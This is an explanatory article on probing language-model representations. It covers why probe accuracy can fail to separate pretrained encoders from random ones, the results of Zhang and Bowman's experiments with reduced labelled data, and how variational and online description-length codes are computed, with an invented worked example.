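# Description length and sample efficiency as tests that separate pretrained encoders from random ones

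## Why can probe accuracy fail to tell a pretrained encoder from a random one?

Probing tests what information a neural network's internal vectors carry. Researchers apply it mostly to language models, which are pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text, typically by predicting words from the words around them. The text does not mark which words are nouns or which phrase is the subject of which verb. A probing experiment tests whether a simple classifier can still predict these distinctions from the pretrained network's vectors.

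*Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) uses the example sentence "The Met is closing soon". Part-of-speech tagging labels each word with its grammatical category, here determiner, noun, verb, verb and adverb. "Met" is the difficult word because it can also be the past tense of "meet". A human reader can tell that it is a noun here, referring to the museum, from the "The" before it and the "is" after it.

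The encoder is the network under study. It takes in the whole sentence and produces a vector for each word, usually several hundred numbers long, called the word's representation. The probe is a small separate classifier that receives only the vector for "Met" and outputs a tag. Experimenters train the probe on words tagged by human annotators while keeping the encoder's weights frozen. If the probe then tags "Met" as a noun in sentences outside its training data, it is natural to infer that evidence from "the" and "is" has reached the vector for "Met".

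A probe's accuracy of 97 per cent on part-of-speech tagging may owe as much to word identities and to the probe's own training as to the encoder. Many words take the same tag nearly everywhere they occur. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) report that giving each word its most frequent tag from the training data, without an encoder, is right 89.9 per cent of the time on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of tagged Wall Street Journal text. The probe also learns from its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses nothing of its input, a sufficiently expressive probe can learn any task from it, given enough labelled examples.

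### The random encoder as a baseline

A random encoder has the same architecture as the pretrained one, but its weights are random and untrained. The experimenter passes the same sentences through both encoders, trains the same kind of probe on each set of vectors with the same labels, and compares the probes' accuracy. Only pretraining differs between the two runs. If the probe does as well on the random encoder, its accuracy on the pretrained one is not evidence that the encoder learned anything in pretraining.

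Comparing a pretrained encoder with chance-level guessing, or with a probe on word vectors that ignore context, can't show whether accuracy comes from the encoder's training or its architecture, because these baselines remove both. The architecture provides a good deal of information even without training. A recurrent network reads a sentence word by word and carries a running state along, so its state at "Met" depends on the preceding "the" even if its weights are random. Zhang and Bowman connect the random-encoder baseline to reservoir computing, an older technique in which engineers leave a random recurrent network untouched and train only a read-out classifier on its states. Engineers have applied this technique to problems including speech recognition and time-series prediction.

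A probe can be nearly as accurate on a random encoder as on a pretrained one. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) compared ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, with a copy that had random weights everywhere above the word embeddings. These embeddings are vectors that represent words without context. The probe had about 2.07 million tagged words to train on and 48 tags to choose from. On the first layer above the embeddings, it reached 97.8 per cent accuracy with the pretrained encoder and 95.7 per cent with the random one.

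The 2.1-point gap between the encoders is too large to be sampling error. It amounts to about 4,450 of the 212,121 words in the test set, and the error rate with the random encoder, 4.3 per cent, is almost double the 2.2 per cent with the pretrained one. Accuracy therefore ranks the two encoders correctly here, but a researcher who saw only the random encoder's accuracy of 95.7 per cent would have taken it as strong evidence that the encoder represents parts of speech. A probe on the embeddings alone scored 91.3 per cent. Random weights account for 4.4 of the 6.5 points that the first context layer adds to that score, and pretraining accounts for the other 2.1.

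Part-of-speech tagging leaves unusually little room for learned weights to improve accuracy, though. Tenney, Xia and colleagues introduced this random version of ELMo in *What do you learn from context?* (2019) and tested it on a suite of syntactic and semantic labelling tasks. Overall, they attributed more than 70 per cent of ELMo's improvement over its embeddings to the learned weights. In Voita and Titov's part-of-speech figures, that share is about a third.

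Zhang and Bowman attributed the strong performance of random encoders to memorisation. They suggested that, with enough labelled data, a probe can identify the neighbouring words from a random vector and memorise the tag that goes with each configuration. They tested the first step by training classifiers to name the word a fixed number of positions away, given only the vector at the current position. Untrained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, the type of recurrent network that ELMo also uses) beat every trained one. A probe on a random encoder can therefore identify neighbouring words, but this does not show that the tagging probe relies on them.

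*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small demonstration of this problem using BERT, a widely studied language model from 2018, with all its weights randomised. A simple probe on the vectors for 300 sentences from film reviews still predicted better than chance whether a sentence was positive or negative. The paper recommends comparing any such finding with the result for a randomised network of the same architecture, since an effect that is well above chance can be only slightly above that baseline.

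On some tasks, though, random encoders score far below pretrained ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested how well four kinds of probe could separate true from false statements using vectors from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. With random weights, the probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. With pretrained weights, all four scored 1.0. A plausible reason is that the individual words in a statement give little evidence of whether it is true, whereas knowing that a word is "the" is nearly enough to determine its part of speech. A random encoder comes closer to a pretrained one when a probe can solve more of the task from word identities.

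### Two remedies from before 2020

Before Voita and Titov proposed an alternative to accuracy, researchers had tried to make accuracy better at separating pretrained encoders from random ones by restricting the probe. Zhang and Bowman trained it on 10 per cent and then 1 per cent of the labelled sentences, and accuracy fell far more for the random encoder than for the pretrained ones.

Hewitt and Liang made the probe smaller and used control tasks to decide how small. A control task keeps the inputs and label set of a real task but gives each distinct word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Pretraining cannot have taught an encoder these labels, so a probe can score well on them only by memorising each word's label.

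Their standard probe, with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, scored 97.3 per cent on real part-of-speech tags from ELMo's first layer and 92.8 per cent on random tags. It was evidently large enough to memorise the tags for most of a vocabulary. With ten hidden units, the probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags but only 80.6 per cent on the random ones.

This remedy distinguishes real labels from random labels rather than pretrained encoders from random ones, but Hewitt and Liang combined the two contrasts in one comparison. They ran an untrained LSTM over ELMo's trained embeddings and fitted a linear probe, which has no hidden layer, to its outputs. The probe tagged 96.3 per cent of words correctly, against 96.6 for ELMo's second layer. On the control task, its accuracy was about 75.7 per cent, against 65.2 for ELMo. Tagging accuracy was therefore nearly equal, but word identities were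 easier to recover from the random encoder, which fits the memorisation account.

Both remedies require the experimenter to choose how much to cut the training data or shrink the probe. Cutting either widens the gap, but the accuracy figures don't show how far to go, and a setting that suits one task may harm results on another. When Hewitt and Liang cut the training data for the harder task of finding the word each word depends on grammatically, accuracy on the real labels also dropped considerably. Voita and Titov want a measure that counts the probe's effort directly, mainly to avoid this manual search for settings.

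### Three different random encoders

The experiments on this question use the phrase "random encoder" for networks that differ in ways that matter.

Zhang and Bowman's random encoder is an LSTM whose weights, including the word embeddings, are all random. They drew the weights uniformly from between −0.1 and 0.1 and set the bias terms to zero. Each word's vector therefore identifies the word but carries no information about its similarity to other words. The vector for "museum" is no more likely to be close to the one for "gallery" than to the one for "soon". A probe on these embeddings alone reached roughly 90 per cent accuracy, about the same as the most-frequent-tag rule. It could hardly do better, because it had to learn the tag of every word from labelled examples.

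Tenney and colleagues built a version of ELMo with random upper layers, which Voita and Titov reused. It keeps ELMo's trained embeddings, which a small network computes from the letters of each word, and replaces all the weights above them with random orthonormal matrices. Multiplying vectors by a square orthonormal matrix rotates or reflects them, which preserves the distances between them. This encoder is only partly random. Its 95.7 per cent accuracy on part-of-speech tagging relies on pretrained embeddings, and comparing it with full ELMo isolates what the layers above the embeddings learned.

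Ray Choudhury and Kalra re-initialised BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, to their state before pretraining, so the embeddings are again random. Both are transformers, networks in which each layer updates every word's vector using all the others in the sentence at once, without passing a running state from word to word.

A result for one of these encoders may not hold for another, most obviously because their embeddings differ. If a probe on the fully random LSTM does badly with few labelled examples, part of the cause may be that most test words did not appear in those examples, and their random embeddings carry no information about which words are similar. ELMo with random upper layers would not have the same problem, because its trained embedding for an unfamiliar word ending in "-ing" resembles those of other such words. The encoders also differ in how they incorporate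 context. Zhang and Bowman found that neighbouring words are easy to recover from LSTMs, but whether this holds for a re-initialised transformer would need to be tested separately.

Newer papers describe other baselines. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) leaves the transformer layers of its baseline random but trains the embeddings on the labelled task, so this baseline gets more help than any of the three encoders above. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other options, such as re-initialising a single block of layers or taking a checkpoint from partway through pretraining, and treats them as ways to answer different questions. For example, randomising only the upper layers tests whether the embeddings already held the information.

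### Log loss in bits

Accuracy records only whether the probe's top choice was right. A probe in fact outputs a probability for every tag, and log loss uses the probability that it gave to the true one. For a representation x with true label y, the loss in bits is

−log₂ p(y | x).

If the probe gives the true label a probability of 1/2, the loss is 1 bit. At a probability of 1/4, the loss is 2 bits, because 1/4 is 1/2 squared, and at a probability of 1 it is zero. For a uniform guess over the 48 tags in Voita and Titov's data, the loss is log₂ 48, or about 5.6 bits per word.

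Two probes with the same accuracy can have very different losses. Suppose that both correctly tag "Met" as a noun, one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.4 and the rest spread thinly over the other tags. The first has a loss of 0.15 bits and the second 1.32. Losses also differ between mistakes. A probe that gives the true tag a probability of 1/1,024 has a loss of 10 bits, five times that of a probe that gives it 1/4, but accuracy counts each as one error if another tag ranked higher. Summed over all the words in a dataset, the loss is also the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations and the trained probe, and the codelength measure builds on this fact.

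## How does the gap change when the probe gets fewer labelled examples?

With all the labelled data, Zhang and Bowman's probe tagged parts of speech about 3 percentage points less accurately on a random encoder than on their best pretrained one. With 1 per cent of the data, the gap was about 20 points. Much of the increase comes from the word embeddings rather than what the encoder learned about context. On some other comparisons, the random encoder does better.

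### The experiment

To compare pretraining tasks, Zhang and Bowman kept the text source and LSTM size fixed and varied what the network had to predict. Their language models predict the next word. The other three tasks pair the encoder with a decoder, a second network that produces a sentence from the encoder's vectors. That sentence is a German version of the input in translation, a neighbouring sentence from the same text in skip-thought training, and the input itself in autoencoding.

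They pretrained on between 1 and 63 million sentences (at most 5 million for translation) and built two versions of each decoder, one with attention and one without. Attention gives the decoder access to the encoder's vector for every input word. Their appendix lists 28 pretrained encoders and two random ones. The strongest are the bidirectional language models, which join the vectors of a model that reads forwards and one that reads backwards.

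They trained the probe, which had one hidden layer of 1,000 units, on part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags and on supertagging in combinatory categorial grammar (CCG) with 1,327 tags. Each supertag specifies how a word combines with the words around it. For example, the supertag of "the" in "the office" is NP/N, which means it takes a noun on its right and forms a noun phrase. A sentence's supertags nearly determine its grammatical structure, so supertagging relies more on context than part-of-speech tagging does.

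Each labelled corpus has about 50,000 sentences. Zhang and Bowman sampled 10 per cent and then 1 per cent of the training sentences, so the smallest training set had at most about 500.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The language model is the bidirectional one pretrained on 63 million sentences. The random encoder's scores come from the first of the two sets of random weights, and the scores from the second set differ by at most 1.1 points.

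| Representation | Part of speech, all labels | 10% | 1% | CCG, all labels | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, best layer | 96.9 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 83.9 |
| Language model, embeddings only | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.7 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Random encoder, first layer | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
| Random encoder, embeddings only | 90.2 | 88.3 | 79.1 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 59.3 |
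| Most frequent tag for each word | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |

The part-of-speech gap between the language model's best layer and the random encoder's first layer grows from 3.2 to 5.6 to 20.3 points as the probe gets fewer labelled examples. The CCG gap grows from 7.7 to 13.1 to 23.0 points. With 1 per cent of the labels, the random encoder's first layer does worse than the most-frequent-tag rule on both tasks.

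The change on CCG looks smaller when measured as a ratio of errors. With all the labels, the probe makes 2.1 times as many errors on the random encoder as on the language model, and with 1 per cent of the labels it makes 2.4 times as many. The gap in percentage points grows mostly because both probes get much worse. For part of speech, the error ratio rises from 2.0 to 4.9, so the random encoder falls further behind on both measures.

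### How many more labels does the random encoder need?

We can also use the scores in the table to estimate roughly how much data each encoder needs for the same result. Zhang and Bowman don't report this estimate.

For part of speech, the probe on the language model reaches 94.8 per cent accuracy with 1 per cent of the labels, while the probe on the random encoder reaches only 93.7 per cent with all of them. The random encoder would therefore need more than 100 times as many labels to match the language model, and it might never reach 94.8 per cent.

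The factor is smaller on CCG. The random encoder reaches 85.4 per cent accuracy with all the labels, while the language model reaches 83.9 per cent with 1 per cent of them and 90.1 per cent with 10 per cent. The random encoder therefore needs between 10 and 100 times as many labels to reach the same accuracy. If the language model's accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the training set size between those two points, the factor is a little under 60.

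The factor is smaller partly because the language model also loses accuracy on CCG. When the labels are cut to 1 per cent, its accuracy falls by 9.2 points on CCG and only 2.1 on part of speech. A few hundred sentences are unlikely to contain all 1,327 supertags, and a probe can't learn to assign a tag that is missing from its training data, however good the encoder is.

The amount and type of pretraining also matter. With 1 per cent of the part-of-speech labels, the bidirectional language model pretrained on only 1 million sentences scores 93.8 per cent, matching the random encoder with all the labels. It therefore needs about 100 times fewer labels. The best translation and skip-thought encoders need between 10 and 100 times fewer.

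### Memorising neighbouring words

Zhang and Bowman's memorisation account can also explain the random encoder's steep decline. A probe needs many tagged sentences to memorise which tags go with which word combinations, and 1 per cent of the training data contains few of the combinations in the test set. If this account is right, random encoders should also do better when test items repeat the training data.

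Their evidence was the word-identity test, in which untrained LSTMs beat every trained one. They restricted the answers to about 1,000 words that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the Wall Street Journal text, which leaves out the very common words that are easy to guess.

In both trained and untrained encoders, immediate neighbours were easier to recover from the first layer, while more distant words tended to be easier to recover from the second. Zhang and Bowman conclude that trained encoders must represent some syntax beyond word identity, because they give higher tagging accuracy even though neighbouring words are harder to recover from them.

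That conclusion relies on exact word identity being the right measure of what a vector retains about its neighbours. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, point out that a classifier may fail to name the neighbouring word but still recover a similar one, such as another inflected form of the same verb. For many tasks this would be almost as useful. A trained encoder could therefore score lower on word identity while keeping most of the information about the neighbours that a tagging probe needs.

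The word-identity test on pretrained BERT and ELMo used a smaller probe of 64 hidden units and a vocabulary of 8,282 words. From BERT's third layer, the probe named the next word correctly 62.3 per cent of the time, against about 12 per cent or less from the embedding layer. From the second layer, it named the previous word correctly 51.2 per cent of the time. Even from the best layers, accuracy fell to about 24 per cent for words two steps away and 15 per cent for words three steps away. From ELMo's first layer, accuracy was about 44 per cent for either immediate neighbour.

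These results led Kunz and Kuhlmann to propose the context-only hypothesis, that a probe uses only the identities of the neighbouring words. They argue that a study should rule this out before claiming that an encoder represents linguistic structure. They consider a random contextual encoder a stronger baseline than random embeddings or random labels, because it can contain the same information about the neighbours. But this baseline doesn't rule out the hypothesis, since the pretrained encoder may just compress the neighbouring words into a more convenient form.

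This objection applies as much to the gap at 1 per cent of the labels as to the gap at 100 per cent, because a convenient compression of the context would also let a probe learn from fewer examples. Still, the low-label results show that pretraining put the relevant information into a form that is easier to learn from. Kunz and Kuhlmann themselves recommend describing representations as more or less helpful for learning a task.

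### How much of the gap comes from the embeddings?

The random encoder in these experiments has random embeddings, which are a serious handicap when the probe has few labels. With all the part-of-speech labels, random embeddings score only 0.4 points below trained ones. With 1 per cent of the labels, they score 10.6 points below, at 79.1 per cent against 89.7 per cent.

This is probably because a small training set leaves out much of the vocabulary, and only trained embeddings help the probe guess the tags of unfamiliar words. That would also explain why trained embeddings beat the most-frequent-tag rule by almost 8 points at this size. Zhang and Bowman describe that rule as an upper limit on what the embedding layer can achieve, which is roughly true with all the labels but clearly false with 1 per cent of them.

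With 1 per cent of the labelled examples, the language model's best layer for part of speech is 15.7 points ahead of the random encoder's best layer, which is now the embedding layer. About two thirds of this gap is between the two models' embeddings. The other 5.1 points are what the language model gains by adding context.

For CCG, by contrast, most of the gap comes from context, as one would expect from a task that depends on how words combine. With 1 per cent of the labels, trained embeddings score 8.2 points higher than random ones, but context adds 16.4 points to the language model's score and only 1.6 to the random encoder's.

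Tenney and colleagues' partly random ELMo keeps the trained embeddings, so the part of the gap that comes from embeddings should mostly disappear. The factor of more than 100 for part of speech can't be assumed to hold for that encoder.

When labels are scarce, context can make a random encoder worse. On part of speech with 1 per cent of the labels, its accuracy drops from 79.1 per cent at the embeddings to 74.5 at the first layer and 68.7 at the second. With all the labels, the first layer was 3.5 points better than the embeddings. This fits the memorisation account, because each layer mixes more of the surrounding words into the vector, and a probe that has seen too few combinations to use them has more trouble picking out the word itself. On CCG, the first layer still beats the embeddings, but only slightly.

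### Comparisons that the random encoder wins

Pretraining does not guarantee a better score than the random encoder's. When the probe is trained on all the part-of-speech labels, the random encoder beats 11 of the 28 pretrained encoders, comparing the best layer of each. Those 11 are the eight autoencoders and three of the skip-thought encoders, including both that Zhang and Bowman pretrained on only 1 million sentences. On CCG, the random encoder beats 14 of the 28.

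The autoencoders had learned to reproduce their input almost perfectly. Their perplexity, which measures how uncertain the decoder is about each word, was close to 1, the lowest possible value. But an encoder can achieve this by passing the words through nearly unchanged, which requires no knowledge of syntax. The best autoencoder scored 93.1 per cent on part of speech, slightly less than the random encoder.

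Four of the 14 encoders that score below the random encoder on CCG are forward-only language models. The largest, pretrained on 63 million sentences, scored 84.9 per cent against the random encoder's 85.4. The random encoder reads in both directions, which helps because a word's supertag often depends on what follows it. With all the labels, at least, reading in both directions helped slightly more than pretraining did. A fair test of what the forward-only models learned would need a random encoder that also reads only forwards.

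With 1 per cent of the labels, all 28 pretrained encoders beat the random one on both tasks. The forward model that had lost narrowly on CCG with more labels is now about 15 points ahead. For the forward language models, the smaller training set seems to reveal learning that the larger one had hidden. But for the autoencoders on part of speech, the best layer at this size is nearly always the embedding layer, so their advantage may come mainly from better word vectors.

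The crossover also means that no single factor can express how much more data the random encoder needs. The autoencoder that scored 93.1 per cent with all the labels scored 90.3 with a tenth of them and 82.3 with a hundredth. It needs fewer labels than the random encoder to reach about 82 per cent, but more to reach 93.7 per cent. Zhang and Bowman write that autoencoders outperform random encoders with 10 per cent of the labels, but their scores show this only for CCG. On part of speech, the random encoder is still ahead by a few tenths of a point.

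Whether pretraining helps therefore depends on how well the pretraining task suits the labels, including for recent models in other fields. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) compared networks pretrained on recordings of brain activity with randomly initialised copies of the same architecture. They fitted linear probes to the frozen vectors and used separate validation data to choose the layer. For half of the models, the random copy matched or beat the pretrained one at classifying sleep stages and emotions. A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 study that repeated Zhang and Bowman's experiment with language transformers, so the factors they identified remain results about LSTMs.

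### Fewer than a thousand examples

One per cent of the treebank still contains thousands of tagged words. Kunz and Kuhlmann used smaller training sets, of 64 to 4,096 word pairs from grammatically annotated sentences. In one task, the probe predicted the grammatical relation between two words, such as a noun and its determiner. In the other, it predicted whether one word depended on the other.

Kunz and Kuhlmann compared BERT's sixth layer, which performed best on both tasks, with its embedding layer rather than with a random encoder. The embeddings gave higher accuracy with up to 1,024 examples on the first task and up to 512 on the second. The sixth layer overtook them only with larger training sets. Kunz and Kuhlmann had expected the opposite, reasoning that structure the encoder represents well should be easy to find with few examples. They suggest that a probe first learns simple cues,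 such as the word "the" marking a determiner, and that these cues are clearest in vectors that represent only the word itself.

ELMo gave a similar result for a less obvious reason. When the probe has few examples, the length of the vectors can determine which representation scores higher. ELMo's embeddings have 512 dimensions and its contextual layers have 1,024, and the original embeddings scored lower than the first contextual layer at every training size. Kunz and Kuhlmann then joined each embedding to a copy of itself, which doubled its length without adding any information. The doubled embeddings beat the contextual layer until the probe had seen about 2,000 examples, but after full training they scored 72.9 per cent against the layer's 85.7.

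This problem does not affect comparisons between an encoder and its random copy at the same layer, because their vectors have the same length, but it does affect comparisons between embeddings and higher layers. Zhang and Bowman's embeddings were half as long as their contextual vectors, so length is unlikely to explain why the random embeddings beat the random first layer.

The trend in the table can't continue to ever smaller training sets, because with no labels at all, a newly initialised probe can only guess, whichever encoder it uses. The gap between a pretrained and a random encoder must therefore start near zero and grow before it narrows, and Zhang and Bowman's three sizes cover only the part where it narrows. Kunz and Kuhlmann looked for a theoretical rule for when a training set is too small for a probe to learn a task from scratch, but found only rules of thumb. They recommend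 plotting accuracy over a range of sizes.

### Reducing a learning curve to one number

Learning curves are hard to compare across many encoders and tasks. *oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) tested language models on eight reasoning tasks, usually with seven training sizes from 62 to about 4,000 examples, and summarised each curve with two numbers. MAX is the highest accuracy on the curve. WS is a weighted average that counts accuracy with few examples most, because the weights fall linearly as the training set grows.

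MAX and WS can differ widely. One task was to choose "younger" or "older" to complete a sentence comparing two ages. The large version of RoBERTa and a variant of BERT both had a MAX of 100 per cent, but RoBERTa's WS was 98 and the BERT variant's was 82. A baseline that used GloVe vectors, which represent each word without context, had a MAX of 79 and a WS of 58. On another task, judging how often statements such as "a chicken has horns" are true, the same baseline had a MAX of 56 and a WS of 46, and RoBERTa did no better, at 55 and 44.

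However, the size of the gap depends on the choice of weights. Averaging the part-of-speech scores in the table with weights of 3, 2 and 1, from the smallest training set to the largest, puts the language model 12.5 points ahead of the random encoder's first layer. With equal weights, the lead is 9.7 points. The data provide no basis for choosing between the two sets of weights.

In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) proposed a more principled summary, the online codelength. It adds up the model's log loss on each new batch of examples before the model trains on that batch, and they relate it to the area under the learning curve. They used it to capture a difference that final accuracy misses. In their hypothetical example, one model reaches 90 per cent accuracy after a hundred examples and never improves, while another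 needs a million examples to reach 90 per cent and levels off at 92. The second has the higher final accuracy, but the first is arguably the better learner.

They fine-tuned whole networks instead of training probes on frozen ones. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, BERT scored 86.5 on F1, a measure of overlap between the predicted and correct answers. Training it first on other labelled tasks, including other question-answering datasets, raised F1 only to 87.1 but reduced the codelength from 102.4 to 31.7 kilobits.

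Much of that saving came from the output layer, which the additional tasks had already trained to select an answer. The model could therefore make useful predictions on the first 10,000 examples, whereas Yogatama and colleagues calculated the ordinary BERT's codelength on those examples from a uniform guess. Talmor and colleagues' WS has a similar problem, because in most of their tasks the language models started with a pretrained output layer and the GloVe baseline with a random one. When comparing a pretrained encoder with a random one, both probes should start untrained so that neither encoder benefits from a better classifier.

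Codelength also includes the losses from early predictions, when the probe has seen few examples. Yogatama and colleagues note that a model that does much worse at the beginning may struggle to catch up in total codelength, even if its later predictions are as good. If a random encoder's probe needs many examples to become accurate, those early losses would still count in its total, however small the difference in final accuracy.

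## How is a description length computed from a probe?

A codelength is the number of bits it takes to send a dataset's labels to someone who already has the inputs. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) describes this with a sender, Alice, who has the inputs and labels, and a receiver, Bob, who has only the inputs. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

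Blier and Ollivier used images as inputs. Voita and Titov used an encoder's representations instead, so the codelength depends on how well a probe can predict the labels from those representations. In these experiments, the researchers calculate how long the message would be without transmitting it.

### Encoding labels with a shared probe

Suppose first that Alice and Bob both have the same trained probe. Alice can then use its probabilities to give likely labels short codes and unlikely ones long codes. For n labels, the best code of this kind, called the Shannon–Huffman code, takes

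L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits, plus at most one bit for the whole message. This is the probe's log loss summed over the dataset. Bob can decode the message because his copy of the probe gives him the same probabilities.

The uniform code needs no probe. It gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, so encoding n labels takes n log₂ K bits. Voita and Titov's control-task experiment had 950,028 training words and 45 tags, so the uniform code would take about 5.2 million bits. Compression is the uniform codelength divided by the codelength achieved. Blier and Ollivier's "compression ratio" is the inverse, so their 0.27 corresponds to a compression of about 3.7.

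Compression can exceed 1 even when the representations don't help. If one of two labels occurs 90 per cent of the time, a code based on that frequency alone uses 0.47 bits per label instead of 1, a compression of 2.1. Uneven label frequencies don't affect a comparison between two encoders on the same labels, because they help both equally.

Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, because she trained it on labels that he lacks. The codelength therefore has to include the bits needed to get the probe to him. Otherwise Alice could train a probe large enough to memorise every label, and the log loss would fall almost to zero whatever the representations contained.

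Blier and Ollivier demonstrated this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, by replacing the true labels with random ones. A network with ordinary training could memorise the random labels, but when they included the bits needed to encode the weights, the codelength converged to that of the uniform code. They also proved that if the labels are independent and uniformly random, any given code has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of saving more than 11 bits on the whole dataset relative to the uniform code.

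In Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, each distinct word has a random label that it keeps wherever it appears. Bob needs to learn each word's label only once, so Alice can compress the labels well below the uniform codelength.

### The variational code

The most direct way to give Bob the probe is to send its weights before the labels. Voita and Titov's standard probe has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and takes vectors of length 1,024 as input, so it has about 2.07 million weights. At the usual 32 bits per weight, the probe alone would take up 66 million bits, almost 13 times as many as the uniform code needs for the labels.

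Most of those bits are wasted, since small changes to most weights barely alter the probe's predictions. The variational code saves bits by sending each weight only as precisely as the predictions require. Alice and Bob first agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over the weights that doesn't depend on the labels. Alice then fits a second distribution, β, which describes a range of suitable values for each weight. The codelength is

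L_var = KL(β ‖ α) + E_{θ∼β} [−Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)].

The first term is the description length of the weights. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between β and α, which is zero if β equals α and grows as β becomes more specific. The second term is the description length of the labels, computed as the total log loss averaged over probes whose weights θ are drawn from β.

For example, suppose the prior for one weight is a bell curve centred on zero. If the labels give no reason to change it, β stays the same as α and sending the weight takes no bits. If Alice needs a curve half as wide, still centred on zero, it takes about 0.46 bits. A curve 1/1,024 as wide as the prior takes about 9.3 bits, and each further halving adds about one more. A less precise weight takes fewer bits, just as a rounded number takes fewer digits. Moving the centre away from zero also adds bits.

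Alice still has to send a specific value for each weight, which takes more bits than the formula counts. The formula relies on the bits-back argument. Alice can let the bits of an unrelated message determine which values she picks from β. Once Bob has the labels, he can work out β himself and recover that message from her choices. The formula therefore subtracts the message's bits from the number needed to send the weights.

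Training the probe to minimise L_var makes a weight precise only if doing so reduces the log loss by more than the bits it adds. Voita and Titov used a version of this method, published by Louizos and colleagues in 2017, with a prior that favours removing whole neurons, so training also prunes the probe. On ELMo's first layer, the probe kept 664 of its 1,024 inputs for real part-of-speech tags, and its two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35. For the control task, it kept 824 inputs, and the hidden layers shrank to 272 and 260 units. Hewitt and Liang had to try several probe sizes to find a suitable one, whereas this method determines the size during training.

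### The online code

With the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She and Bob agree in advance on the probe's architecture, its training procedure and the random seed, and then proceed in blocks:

1. Alice sends the first block of labels with the uniform code, because there is no trained probe yet.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on that block. With the same labels, procedure and seed, they get identical weights.
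3. Alice encodes the next block using the probe's probabilities, and Bob decodes it with his copy.
4. They train a new probe from scratch on all the labels sent so far and repeat step 3 until Bob has every label.

If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂, and so on up to t_S = n, and θᵢ are the weights after training on the first tᵢ labels, the codelength is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations),

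where i runs from 1 to S − 1. Voita and Titov's first block ends at 0.1 per cent of the data. Each later block ends at about twice the point where the previous one did, until the eleventh reaches 100 per cent. Computing the codelength takes ten probes, because the first block needs none. With 950,028 words, the first block has about 950 labels, and the last has half the dataset.

Memorisation alone doesn't shorten this code, because the probe always encodes labels it has not yet trained on and so has to generalise from earlier blocks. A complicated probe lengthens the code indirectly, through high losses on the blocks that Alice sends before the probe has enough data.

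The online codelength is also a sum over the loss-data curve, which plots the probe's expected loss against the number of training examples. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) treats the usual validation accuracy as a slice through this curve at one training-set size, whereas the online code adds up the losses at every size. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) gives the exact version: when every block is a single label, the codelength is the area under the curve.

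Computing the description length exactly would require training a new probe for each label. According to *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021), the compute this takes grows with the square of the dataset size, and encoding labels in larger blocks gives an upper bound on the description length. The last label in a large block gets a longer code than necessary because the probe has not trained on the labels just before it. On a graph of code length per label, the blocks replace the falling curve with a staircase that lies above it.

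### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Alice has 1,000 labels from four classes, so the uniform code takes 2 bits per label, or 2,000 bits in all. She sends them in blocks that end at labels 100, 200, 400 and 1,000, once with encoder A's representations and once with encoder B's.

| Labels | Encoder A, bits per label | Encoder A, bits in block | Encoder B, bits per label | Encoder B, bits in block |
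|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 0.6 | 60 | 1.8 | 180 |
| 201–400 | 0.4 | 80 | 1.4 | 280 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.3 | 180 |
| Total | | 460 | | 840 |

The compression is 2,000/460, or about 4.3, for encoder A and 2,000/840, or about 2.4, for encoder B.

By the last block, the two probes have similar losses, 0.2 and 0.3 bits per label, and their accuracies would probably be close too. But encoder B's total is 380 bits higher, and 320 of those bits come from labels 101 to 400. Encoder B's probe needs more labels to predict almost as well as encoder A's.

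### Separating the cost of the labels from the cost of the probe

The variational codelength is already the sum of the bits for the weights and the bits for the labels. To split the online codelength in the same way, Voita and Titov train one more probe on the whole dataset. They take its total log loss on the same labels as the data part, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels if Bob already had the final probe. They treat the rest of the online codelength as the model part.

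Suppose this final probe in the invented example has a loss of 0.15 bits per label with encoder A and 0.2 with encoder B. The data part of the description length is then 150 bits for A and 200 for B, which leaves 310 and 640 bits for the model part. Most of the difference between the encoders is in the model part, which here reflects how many labels the probe needs to learn the task.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls the same remainder the regret of the online code. This regret should not be negative with any reasonable training procedure, because the final probe has trained on all the labels and should fit them at least as well as the earlier probes did.

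However, the split depends on which loss one subtracts. If the final probe has memorised its training labels, its loss on them is close to zero, and nearly the whole codelength is attributed to the model. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) instead subtract the final model's loss on new test data. They developed this measure to study how much a language model learns from further training.

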